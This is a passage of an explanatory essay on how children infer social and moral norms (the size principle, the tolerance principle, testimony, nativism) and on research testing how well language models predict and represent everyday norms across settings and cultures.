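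The same reasoning applies to who has to obey a rule. Nichols gives the example of the Mbuti of central Africa, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. Some psychologists explain such rules by a built-in group bias. On their view, a child who hears a group's name and learns its habits automatically assumes that the habits are rules and that they apply only to that group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested a statistical alternative in *Rational learners and parochial norms*.

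In one study, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 cartoon inhabitants, in most conditions a mix of Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, with the words "This is against the rule" for each. They then judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule, including one from the other group. The size of the group that supplied the examples varied. Four offenders from a small minority suggest a rule for that minority, whereas four from a large majority would not be surprising if the rule applied to everyone.

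A second study tested 120 children aged five to eight with two of the group sizes. The table shows how often participants applied the rule to the other group, and what the formula predicts for a learner who initially considers both rules equally likely.

| Share of islanders in the group supplying the examples | Formula | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
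| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults' answers shifted with group size in the predicted direction. An automatic group bias would not produce that shift, because the groups had the same names and habits whatever their size. Among the children, only the seven- and eight-year-olds showed the shift in their judgements. They confined the rule to the sampled group in 33 per cent of usable trials when that group was the minority and 18 per cent when it was the majority. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, including a spiky purple visitor called a Zorg, though the rules they stated in their own words showed some sensitivity to group size. Their judgements fit Moll and colleagues' suggestion that young children learn "the right way" rather than "our way", but these children belonged to neither group, so neither group's rule was "our way" for them.

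Everyone applied the rule more widely than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior that favours rules for everybody, but one fixed prior does not fit the adults' averages. To reach 28 per cent in the first row, a learner would have to start out thinking an island-wide rule about 240 times as likely as a narrow one, while 48 per cent in the last row requires a ratio of only about two. People evidently responded to the group sizes much less than an ideal statistician would. Some may have guessed or ignored the sizes altogether, which the averages would not show.

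Statistical learning may also help explain why people think some rules hold everywhere and others only locally. May gives the example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month. She may assume this is true everywhere until she sees films in which July is a summer month, and then conclude that it depends on the hemisphere. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), report several experiments in which people used agreement as evidence that a moral claim is universally true. If children do the same, they might treat hitting as wrong everywhere partly because they never meet anyone who defends it. Turiel's explanation, that children think about the harm hitting does, could also be true.

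### How many exceptions a rule can survive

So far every example has fitted the rule exactly, but in real communities some people do something else. Children face the same problem with grammar, where most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed" but "go" becomes "went". The linguist Charles Yang proposed the Tolerance Principle to predict when a child will treat such a pattern as a rule. A rule that applies to N cases survives as long as:

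number of exceptions ≤ N / ln N

Yang derived the limit by comparing how long a speaker takes to find a word's form if she stores every word separately with how long she takes if she checks a list of exceptions before applying a rule. For N = 12 the limit is 12/2.48 ≈ 4.8, so a rule can have up to four exceptions. The allowed share of exceptions falls as the number of cases grows, from 40 per cent of 12 to 22 per cent of 100 and 14 per cent of 1,000. A beginner with few examples can therefore settle on a rule despite quite a lot of noise.

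Douglas Guilbeault, Spencer Caplan and Yang reported in *PNAS* in 2026 that the same formula predicts how people settle on a convention. They reanalysed data from a game in Centola and Baronchelli's *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) and from related experiments. In each round, the game pairs players at random and shows them a stranger's face, and each player types a name for it. Players earn money if the two names match and lose some if they don't. Any name works as long as both players choose it, so the convention is purely arbitrary.

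The data covered 264 people in networks of 24, 48 and 96, according to *How People Learn Social Norms*, an unsigned summary of the study. Guilbeault and colleagues reconstructed what each player had seen and compared four models of how she chose her next name:

- imitation: repeat the most recent name that succeeded
- optimisation: choose the most common name in memory
- probability matching: choose each name as often as it occurs in memory
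- threshold: match probabilities until one name fills 8 of 12 memory slots, then stay with it

Once players' memories were full, the threshold model predicted 87.9 per cent of their choices, imitation 81.1 per cent and optimisation 75.2 per cent. Penn Today, the news site of Yang's university, gives the same ranking but a lower figure for optimisation, roughly 60 per cent.

Optimisation did worst early in the game, when it predicted only about 31 per cent of choices. When the leading name filled 48 per cent of a player's memory, an optimiser would always have chosen it, but players chose it about 61 per cent of the time. Strict probability matching would give 48 per cent, so players seem to have favoured the leading name before they committed to it.

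The threshold model also better predicted when a group would abandon its convention. Experimenters had planted players who kept using a different name, and the group dropped the old name once these players made up about a quarter of it. The imitation model predicted that this would happen at 10 per cent. *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can't Copy* (Levitt, 2026) describes a new experiment in which participants had to predict from noisy evidence whether another person would choose red or blue. The threshold model again performed best.

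The participants in these games were adults. The connection with childhood rests on the formula's record in explaining how children learn grammar, and none of these studies tested whether four-year-olds adopt a greeting at the same threshold. The formula is also undefined for a single case, because ln 1 is zero, so it cannot explain why three-year-olds infer a rule from one deliberate action with a piece of junk.

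Agreement also depends on who meets whom. In Centola and Baronchelli's trials, players who kept meeting the same few neighbours did not converge within about 30 rounds, although press accounts describe groups of every size doing so. Local names competed, and the most popular reached about a third of the players on average. A player who types an unusual name loses money, but nobody thinks they have done anything wrong, so the game shows how people learn what others do rather than how they come to think that others ought to do it.

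### The same evidence for a next-token learner

Imagine a player who has met twelve partners, eight of whom called the face Mary and four Anna. A threshold learner now settles on Mary. Suppose instead that a program learns from the same twelve names by reducing next-token loss, with no other information to go on. If it gives Mary the probability p, its average loss is:

loss = −(8/12) ln p − (4/12) ln(1 − p)

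The loss is lowest, at about 0.64, when p is 8/12. Raising p to 0.99 would increase the loss to about 1.54, because the four Annas would add much more to it. The program therefore learns to give Mary a probability of about 67 per cent, and if it picks names at random according to its probabilities, it says Mary about that often. This is probability matching, which people stop doing once they pass the threshold.

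Developers can change this behaviour without retraining the model by adjusting a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the program outputs Mary 80 per cent of the time, and as T approaches zero it always outputs Mary. But it then behaves like the optimisation model rather than the threshold model, since it would also always output a name that led by only five to four to three, when people are still trying out alternatives.

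Post-training changes the probabilities. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies the odds between two replies by e^(d/b), where d is the difference in their reward scores and b is the weight of the penalty. If the odds of Mary over Anna start at 2 to 1, Mary scores one point higher and b is 0.5, the odds rise to about 15 to 1, which gives Mary a probability of about 94 per cent. If Anna scores one point higher instead, Mary's probability falls to about 21 per cent. The probability of a name therefore depends on what raters reward as well as how many people use it.

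The calculation assumes a learner that knows only twelve names. A language model trained on records of many such games could learn that players tend to stick with a name once it dominates, because that would help it predict their next move. It would then reproduce the players' threshold without having used a threshold to learn it. Guilbeault told Levitt that sudden leaps from confusion to understanding distinguish human intelligence from machines. His experiments cannot establish this, because they compare people with simple formulas, not language models. However, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) have had language models play a separate naming game, in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*.

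### Being told, and deciding whom to believe

People tell children many of the rules, so children do not have to infer every norm from behaviour. Nichols gives this kind of learning, which philosophers call testimony, a central place. In a passage May quotes, he says that only a sadistic parent would train a child by reward and punishment instead of telling her the rule. May thinks children need both. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom list the exceptions. Children learn that white lies are an exception when nobody punishes them for telling one, or when someone tells them one and it doesn't hurt much.

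A child who has been told a rule must also decide what it implies for cases it doesn't mention. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 80 adults about a farm with four barns, where the mice had only two rules. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half read that mice must not visit them. Participants rated how permissible it was to visit the green barn on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 1.93 in the first group and 5.74 in the second.

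These answers make sense if the person who wrote the rules knew them all and chose them to be informative. Listing two permitted barns would be pointless if mice could go anywhere. Children aged four to six drew similar conclusions in a simpler version. After hearing two permissions, 23 of 34 said the green barn was not okay, a result just short of statistical significance. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay.

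Children and adults differed when the rules required mice to go into the red and yellow barns. Adults tended to think that a mouse that had done so could also visit the green one, while 23 of 33 children said it could not. Young children seem to infer prohibitions that adults do not, much as they infer rules from a stranger's pointless actions.

Children are also selective about whom they learn from. The science magazine Nautilus summarizes evidence that they are less willing to accept a new word or fact from someone who has called an apple a dog, or who sounds unsure. They learn more readily from a familiar teacher, someone who shares their accent, and even someone experimenters have arbitrarily put on their team. Some of this selectivity appears by 18 months.

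Toddlers also pay attention to what a speaker means, so hearing a word while looking at an object is not enough for them to link the two. In one experiment, an adult said "It's a modi!" while a child of 16 to 19 months was looking at a toy. Typically, the child checked where the adult was looking and took the word to name a different object, hidden in a bucket. When a word comes from a loudspeaker with no speaker in sight, children are reluctant to attach it to what they are looking at.

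These findings concern words and facts, so they are only indirect evidence about norms. Part of the learning they describe is statistical, since a child who stops trusting a speaker after several mistakes has kept a rough record of that person's accuracy. But she keeps this record for particular people and uses it to decide what to learn, whereas the loss used in pre-training counts a token the same regardless of who wrote it. Developers can remove unreliable texts beforehand, and a model may learn that certain kinds of text contain more errors if that improves its predictions. However, the model uses far more data than a child does. Nautilus estimates that a child needs between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth as much language as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and attributes part of the child's efficiency to learning from people she can evaluate.

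Testimony explains changes in norms less well. May points out that Americans of all ages and many religious denominations became more accepting of gay people within a few decades, apparently without an authority telling them to. He suggests that many had a child, friend or colleague who came out, and then found it hard to respect that person's relationship while condemning others like it. Resolving such an inconsistency is a form of reasoning, but it is quite unlike estimating a rule's scope from a sample.

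### Does a statistical learner need built-in hypotheses?

Moral nativists believe that people are born with mental machinery specific to morality. According to the blog essay *Learning Moral Rules* (2018), the most prominent nativists rely on an analogy with the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. Children make fine distinctions that hardly anyone teaches them, such as between causing harm and allowing it. Recorded conversations suggest that parents seldom explain moral rules and mostly say "no" or "don't". Nativists such as John Mikhail, a co-author of the study with the barns, conclude that the distinctions must come from the child. Nichols replies that a few "don'ts" are enough for a learner who uses the size principle.

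But the size principle only ranks the rules a learner has already thought of. The boy in the kitchen could in theory consider countless others, such as a ban on throwing cups on weekdays. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that a learner who gave every logically possible rule the same prior probability would prefer the one that covered only the examples she had seen, and would learn nothing about new cases. So a learner has to find some rules more plausible than others from the start. In their experiment, the two named groups made the two relevant rules obvious.

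The act/omission experiments raise the same problem. One example shifts the odds only by the ratio of the rules' sizes, which would be 3 to 1 for the rules in the kitchen. People who confidently infer from a single case that a rule covers acts but not omissions probably already expected a rule of that kind. A nativist can say that this expectation is innate.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, argue that people learn from other rules to expect a new rule to be about doing something. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of belief an overhypothesis. Someone who opens several bags of marbles and finds that each contains a single colour will expect the next bag to contain a single colour too, without knowing which. In the same way, a child who has learned many rules against doing things may expect the next rule to be of that kind.

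In the first study, some people learned three rules against producing an outcome, and others learned three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In the second study, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In the third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too. The studies show that experience can change what people expect a new rule to cover, but they don't show that experience created those expectations.

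The participants also had to understand acts, outcomes and accidents before they could learn rules that mention them. Defenders of statistical learning can answer that these concepts are not specifically moral. For example, a toddler needs to tell deliberate actions from accidents to learn how to use a tool. Nichols claims that general-purpose learning is enough, and this claim does not require the mind to start out blank. Nativist theories have changed too, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that current ones leave room for culture to elaborate on an innate moral sense.

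Researchers still disagree about whether people are born with anything specific to norms. The strongest candidate may be the idea that an act can be forbidden. Every participant in these experiments was told that an act was "against the rule" and already knew what that meant, so the results cannot show where the idea comes from.

May suggests that artificial intelligence could provide evidence here. If a system without an innate moral faculty failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would count against Nichols's account. Language models do not yet provide this test, because they learn from vastly more text than a child hears, much of it written by adults who state moral distinctions explicitly. If a model can distinguish causing harm from allowing it, that shows that a general learner can pick up the distinction from a large amount of writing. It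 is still unknown whether a child could do so from a few hundred "don'ts".

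## How well do language models know social norms?

Developers train language models on far more writing about manners and morals than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the models very likely know some social norms, though they don't necessarily follow them.

Language models did fairly well even in early tests. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, rewrote twelve well-known developmental experiments as text and gave them to LaMDA, a Google model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback. They scored its replies from 0 to 5 for how closely they matched children's responses. LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding but only 1.34 on causal reasoning. It scored a perfect 5 for preferring characters who help to characters who hinder, the preference Hamlin originally reported in infants. Infants showed no such preference when 37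 laboratories repeated Hamlin's experiment, so LaMDA's replies fit the original finding better than the replication.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, tested models on 12,383 questions based on the school curriculum. Older models did little better than guessing, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-Chat scored only slightly below people. But these questions have right answers, so they don't test judgments of degree on which people disagree, such as how appropriate it is to sing on a bus.

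### Predicting what people find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and chewing gum, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a cinema. In January 2023, 555 American adults rated the resulting 555 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the scenarios, and each one received about 40 ratings.

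The researchers then gave the scenarios to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. They asked it to imagine that people from the United States had rated each scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places without comment. They also explained in the prompt that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. The researchers asked about each scenario five times and averaged the answers.

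GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings (R² = 0.89). Their error was 0.68 points on the ten-point scale, smaller than that of any of the 555 people. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings people could give.

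| Model | Average error | People outperformed | People outperformed, estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

R² ranged from 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.91 for GPT-5. GPT-5 had a higher R² than GPT-4.5 but also a larger average error. This can happen because a constant offset doesn't affect R², so a model that rated everything exactly one point too high would still have a perfect R².

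The design extends a 1974 study whose published averages may have been in the models' training data. Those averages can't explain much of the models' success, because the newer list includes behaviors the 1974 study didn't cover, such as taking selfies and working on a laptop.

### Giving an opinion and predicting an average

Each person rated how appropriate they found the behaviour, while the model predicted the average of everyone's ratings. Suppose half the raters give crying on a bus a 3 and the other half give it a 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error, while every rater is off by 2 points, including those who know that opinion is split.

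In this example the ratings have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter, of 2. When ratings with that standard deviation follow a bell curve, the average distance between one person's rating and the mean is:

2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6

A standard deviation of 2 is realistic for these ratings. Strimling and colleagues report that the average rating for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32, which with about 40 ratings implies a standard deviation of 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0. So a person who knew the norm exactly but gave her own opinion, as asked, would typically miss the average rating by more than twice as much as GPT-4.5.

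The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ, but they defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is, rather than a personal preference. This argument has some merit, since people who hate dogs may still say that it is fine to bring one to the park. But a person can also know that most people accept a practice and rate it low because she disagrees. In Bicchieri's terms, the model was estimating a normative expectation, while people were mainly stating their own views. Strimling and colleagues propose a fairer test in which people, like the model, would predict the average rating.

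GPT-4.5 was about as good a guide to American opinion as asking five or six Americans and averaging their answers. Averaging the ratings of n people gives an expected error of about 1.6/√n, which matches GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 when n is between five and six. The model had room for improvement, because a perfect predictor would have missed by only about 0.26, the error that comes from surveying 40 people.

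Some of the models' mistakes were large. The table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, with average ratings from people and from each model.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
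| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that when people rated reading in church, they pictured worshippers reading hymns and scripture, while most of the models answered as if someone had brought a novel. They take such errors as signs of what a learner can't get from text alone. But GPT-5 rated reading in church too high rather than too low, and it was almost exactly right about reading in class. If one model trained on text gets a scenario right, the other models' mistakes on it don't show that text lacks the information.

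Kissing and mumbling at the movies are better candidates for shared blind spots, because all four models erred in the same direction. Fiction may show more kissing in cinemas than real audiences welcome. Mumbling sounds bad in general but is the most considerate way to talk during a film. Explanations for particular scenarios are guesses, as the researchers say. Across all 555 scenarios, the models' errors were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.60, so the models do share some blind spots.

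### Who objects, and how

A person who knows that an act is inappropriate may still not know who will object to it, or what they will do. The norms for reacting to a breach are called metanorms. A mother may tell her son off for taking a call during a film, but if a stranger lectured him for as long, people might glare at the stranger instead.

Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri, tested whether models know these norms in a 2026 paper, *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They took 450 everyday breaches, such as wearing a brother's underwear, from an existing collection and asked 871 people to judge three each. The raters said how the offender would feel, and how three groups would react and *should* react: relatives and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers.

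People expected a good deal of tolerance. "Do nothing" made up 22 per cent of the reactions they predicted from family and close friends, 38 per cent from acquaintances and 60 per cent from strangers. The share for confronting the offender, verbally or physically, fell from 35 per cent for family and close friends to 12.5 per cent for acquaintances and 8 per cent for strangers.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models. All six predicted sanctions where people expected inaction. The open models especially overpredicted gossip, by up to 66 per cent among acquaintances. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models switched from gossip to telling the offender off, while people still favoured restraint. Shame and guilt made up about 19 per cent of the emotions people predicted for those close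 to an offender, compared with 4 to 11 per cent in the models' answers.

The evidence is too weak to support Rai and colleagues' conclusion that models lack the idea that a decision to sanction depends on what others do and expect. The three large models and one of the open ones did shift in the right direction for strangers, towards "do nothing", but by the wrong amount. The human benchmark also consists of guesses about how others would react, and the researchers note that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If the raters did so here, real observers are more tolerant than the benchmark indicates, and the models are less accurate than they appear.

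Models can also be milder than people. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared the advice of four chatbots with the advice that users of a Reddit relationship forum had endorsed, across 11,565 posts. The chatbots identified many of the same problems as the commenters but were much less likely to tell the poster to act. In cases of abuse or danger where the commenters largely agreed, the chatbots recommended leaving about half as often as the commenters did. The forum's commenters are not typical of people in general, and giving advice is a different task from predicting a reaction. Still, a model that predicts everyone will confront an offender may give very mild advice.

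### Which mug does the speaker mean?

People also use norms to understand each other. If there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them, "Pass me a mug" means the clean one when the speaker is serving drinks and a dirty one when she is washing up. She doesn't need to say which, because she and the listener both know that drinks are served in clean mugs and that dirty mugs get washed.

In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) built a test from such cases. They wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object that fitted the norm got or tied for the most votes, and generated 9,000 variations by computer. The scenes cover seven norms, such as cooking with clean tools and not clearing away things someone is using, and two conflicts between norms.

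Twelve models chose the intended object about 44 per cent of the time on average. The best, GPT-4.1, scored 57 per cent with a plain description of the scene. When the researchers added a list of the relevant norms and a formal description of the scene, the average rose to 70.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 reached 99.6 per cent. The formal description alone made little difference. Abrams and colleagues infer that the models could apply the norms but didn't know them well enough to recall them unprompted.

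But people did not do so well either. Depending on the norm, they picked only the intended object in just 31 to 65 per cent of their answers. They could tick several objects, and 71 to 92 per cent included the intended one. Many scenes were evidently ambiguous, so a model that chose a different object may have made a reasonable guess. In that case, the list would have helped by showing the model which reading the researchers wanted. Most of the models were also small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so these scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

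A newcomer to a group has to find out which of its habits are norms, and she can't rely on the norms she already knows. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a test in which a model joins a community of simulated agents. The agents might enforce one norm, such as using a smiley face in every reply, by excluding those who break it. One agent may also write in lowercase and another may often use exclamation marks, but nobody enforces those habits. Performance varied widely even with a single norm and no such distractions, although the model was a leading one with extra components for tracking norms. Three-year-olds also have trouble with this kind of task, since they take a stranger's pointless action with a piece of rubbish to be a rule.

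### Moral norms and conventions in models

A language model's correct answers to Turiel's questions about hitting and school uniforms would be hard to interpret, because textbooks describe his interviews and children's answers. In pilot tests, Kosoy and colleagues found that LaMDA cited the papers their experiments came from, so they changed names and objects.

In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had GPT-4 explain why moral and conventional transgressions were or weren't wrong. American adults rated its explanations above those of university students. This shows that GPT-4 writes persuasively about norms, but the study didn't test whether it treats the two kinds of transgression differently.

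More recent work looks inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its internal activity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, recorded this activity in 14 models while they processed short descriptions of moral violations, such as harming or cheating someone, and of breaches of convention. For each kind of moral violation they calculated:

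direction = average activity for the moral violations − average activity for the breaches of convention

Yu and colleagues found clear directions for different moral concerns, whereas the difference would have been close to zero if the two sets of descriptions had produced the same activity. When they pushed a model's activity along these directions, its moral judgements shifted predictably. The pattern was already present after pre-training, and post-training altered parts of it. A model can therefore learn to represent moral violations differently from conventional ones by predicting text alone.

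A model can represent two things differently without judging them differently. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) investigated which components produce the judgement. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In some pairs one phrase was morally better, and in others one was better by the standards of etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence. Five annotators who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 pairs remained afterwards.

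The researchers then studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the model's processing of the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed. In each of 14 small and medium-sized models, they tested the ten heads that an earlier search had identified as moral. These heads mattered about as much for other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. They also had much the same effect on phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person. The heads seem to contribute to a general assessment of good and bad rather than to moral judgment in particular.

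The models could nonetheless tell the standards apart. The researchers showed them five examples, had them complete sentences of the form "[phrase] is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards. The models favoured the annotators' standard in 81 to 92 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 20 per cent. But removing information about the standards weakened the preference for the morally better version by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested.

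So models can say which norms are moral and which are conventional. For children, the distinction also affects whether their answers change when a teacher gives permission or the scene moves to another country, and neither study tested whether it does so for models. The shared heads do not by themselves set models apart from children, because psychologists still dispute whether people use the same mental processes to judge theft and bad manners.

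*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* examined how models judge acts that offend without hurting anyone, like cleaning a toilet with the flag. It found that the models' judgements followed how bothersome they rated an act, not how harmful. GPT-5 condemned these acts consistently. Turiel's theory ties moral judgement to harm, so it would not predict this, but it also would not predict the judgements of many of the adults and children whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed in Brazil and the United States.

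Wording can distort all such results, so a result that rests on a single wording may reflect that wording more than the model's knowledge. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models tend to read sentences containing words such as "should" as stating obligations. People do this too, but they rely more on context and would recognise "You should have an umbrella when it rains" as advice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

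### Norms outside the West

The ratings that GPT-4.5 predicted well came from Americans. For other countries, the broadest evidence concerns moral values rather than everyday manners. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026; full study in *PNAS*) compares models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The survey covers six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

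The researchers asked several versions of GPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer the same questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked each question ten times and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models also underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries.

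The prompts were in English, which might have biased the estimates towards English-speaking cultures. To check, the researchers surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries and prompted the models again, using local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, for both. The models still underestimated moral values outside the West. The pattern also appeared with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries.

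These results only partly apply to social norms. A model could be wrong about how strongly Moroccans endorse a general statement about purity and still correctly describe how a guest in Morocco should behave. People in some countries may also agree more readily with survey statements of any kind, which would look like greater moral concern. The GPT versions in the study are now several generations old. Even so, a model that estimates Americans' average ratings to within a point can evidently be much less accurate about people elsewhere.

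The language of the prompt itself affects models' judgements, at least in unclear cases. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), researchers had models rate the same conduct in nine languages. For ambiguous stories about officials who extract money from people, or organisations that betray their members, ratings were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. The researchers link this difference to how corrupt public life is in the countries where people speak these languages. If they are right, writing in a language reflects what its speakers have learned to expect. But they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, and the nine languages differ in many other ways that might explain the result.

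### Text as a record of norms

Writers record norms unevenly, and three kinds of gap might explain where models go wrong. First, people leave out what everybody knows. For example, Abrams and colleagues note that hardly anyone writes down that one shouldn't use a stranger's toothbrush. The adults and children who reasoned about mice and barns assumed that people state rules to be informative, and a writer trying to be informative has no reason to state the obvious. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and argues that people cannot put some of their norms into words at all.

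None of this work measured how often norms appear in training text, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Strimling's study provides some evidence against a strong version of it. The models did well across hundreds of combinations of behavior and setting, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview, for which few writers can have stated a rule. They must have worked out many norms from writing about something else. A missing rule is a more serious problem if the text contains nothing else from which a model could infer it.

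The second gap is that people write about breaches more than about compliance. Suppose a thousand people watch films and ten of them use their phones. People complain online about five of the ten, but mention only one in a hundred of the others, perhaps in a review that praises the audience. The written record then contains five phone users and about ten quiet film-goers, so about a third of the people in it broke the norm, compared with one in a hundred in the cinema.

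A learner that treated this record as a fair sample would be badly wrong about what people do (its empirical expectation, in Bicchieri's terms) but quite right about what they approve of (its normative expectation), which the complaints make plain. The same selection would affect which reactions to a breach get recorded, because a man who noticed the phone and did nothing is less likely to write about it than one who started a shouting match.

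This would explain why models predict too much confrontation. Rai and colleagues list text that overrepresents moral outrage as a possible cause, along with post-training that rewards decisive answers and safety policies that encourage open condemnation. They tested only post-trained models, so they cannot say at which stage the bias arises. One of their results fits the text explanation poorly. If stories about reactions were the main source of error, models should have the most trouble predicting what observers *would* do, but they were worse at predicting what people think observers *should* do.

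The third gap is that some societies produce far more of the available text than others. The evidence for this gap is better, because the errors roughly fit it. Models did worst on regions that contribute little to their training text, and Mohammad Atari, who co-wrote the *PNAS* study, told Dolan that estimates may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom. But those countries also tend to be wealthier and closer to the West, and Atari also suspects post-training, in which raters, who are often Western, may reward replies that suit their own norms. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the same model the survey before and after post-training, since the raters could not have created a skew that was already there.

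## Do language models understand the world as children do?

A child who learns to put her phone away in the cinema already knows, without being told, that a lit screen is hard to ignore in the dark, that the people behind her can see it, and that they came to watch the film. A language model encounters the same norm mostly in text. Some researchers think that models lack this background understanding of things, causes and people, and that their grasp of norms must therefore be shallow. They give several separate reasons, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

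### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks language models have more in common with libraries and printing presses than with minds. Her co-author Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as writing and sound recording do. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that treating large models primarily as intelligent agents is a mistake, because the models let people use information that other people have accumulated.

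Gopnik illustrates this with the folk tale of stone soup, according to the John Templeton Foundation's account of one of her talks. Travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken until the soup is good. The stones stand for the algorithms, and the food stands for what people wrote, labelled and rated. Gopnik (2026) retells the story in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, alongside two others about a golem and a digital child.

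Children also learn by copying, but they can check what they copy against the world. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, looked for this difference in tool use. They asked people and models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. In a separate task, they asked which object goes best with a compass, for which the right answer is the ruler. The table shows how often each group answered correctly across a series of such problems. Guessing would be correct 33 per cent of the time.

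| | Which object goes with the usual tool? | Which object could replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, did far worse than guessing on the second question, presumably because it tended to choose the associated object. GPT-4 came within nine points of the children. The standard errors were about four points for GPT-4 and three for the children, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two.

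The other half of the evidence was about inferring causes. In a "blicket detector" experiment, a machine lights up when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes one of these blocks is enough, and sometimes it takes two. Four-year-olds who could play freely with the machine worked out how it operated. Yiu and colleagues wrote out the children's observations as sentences and gave them to ChatGPT and two Google models, but the models failed to infer how the machine worked.

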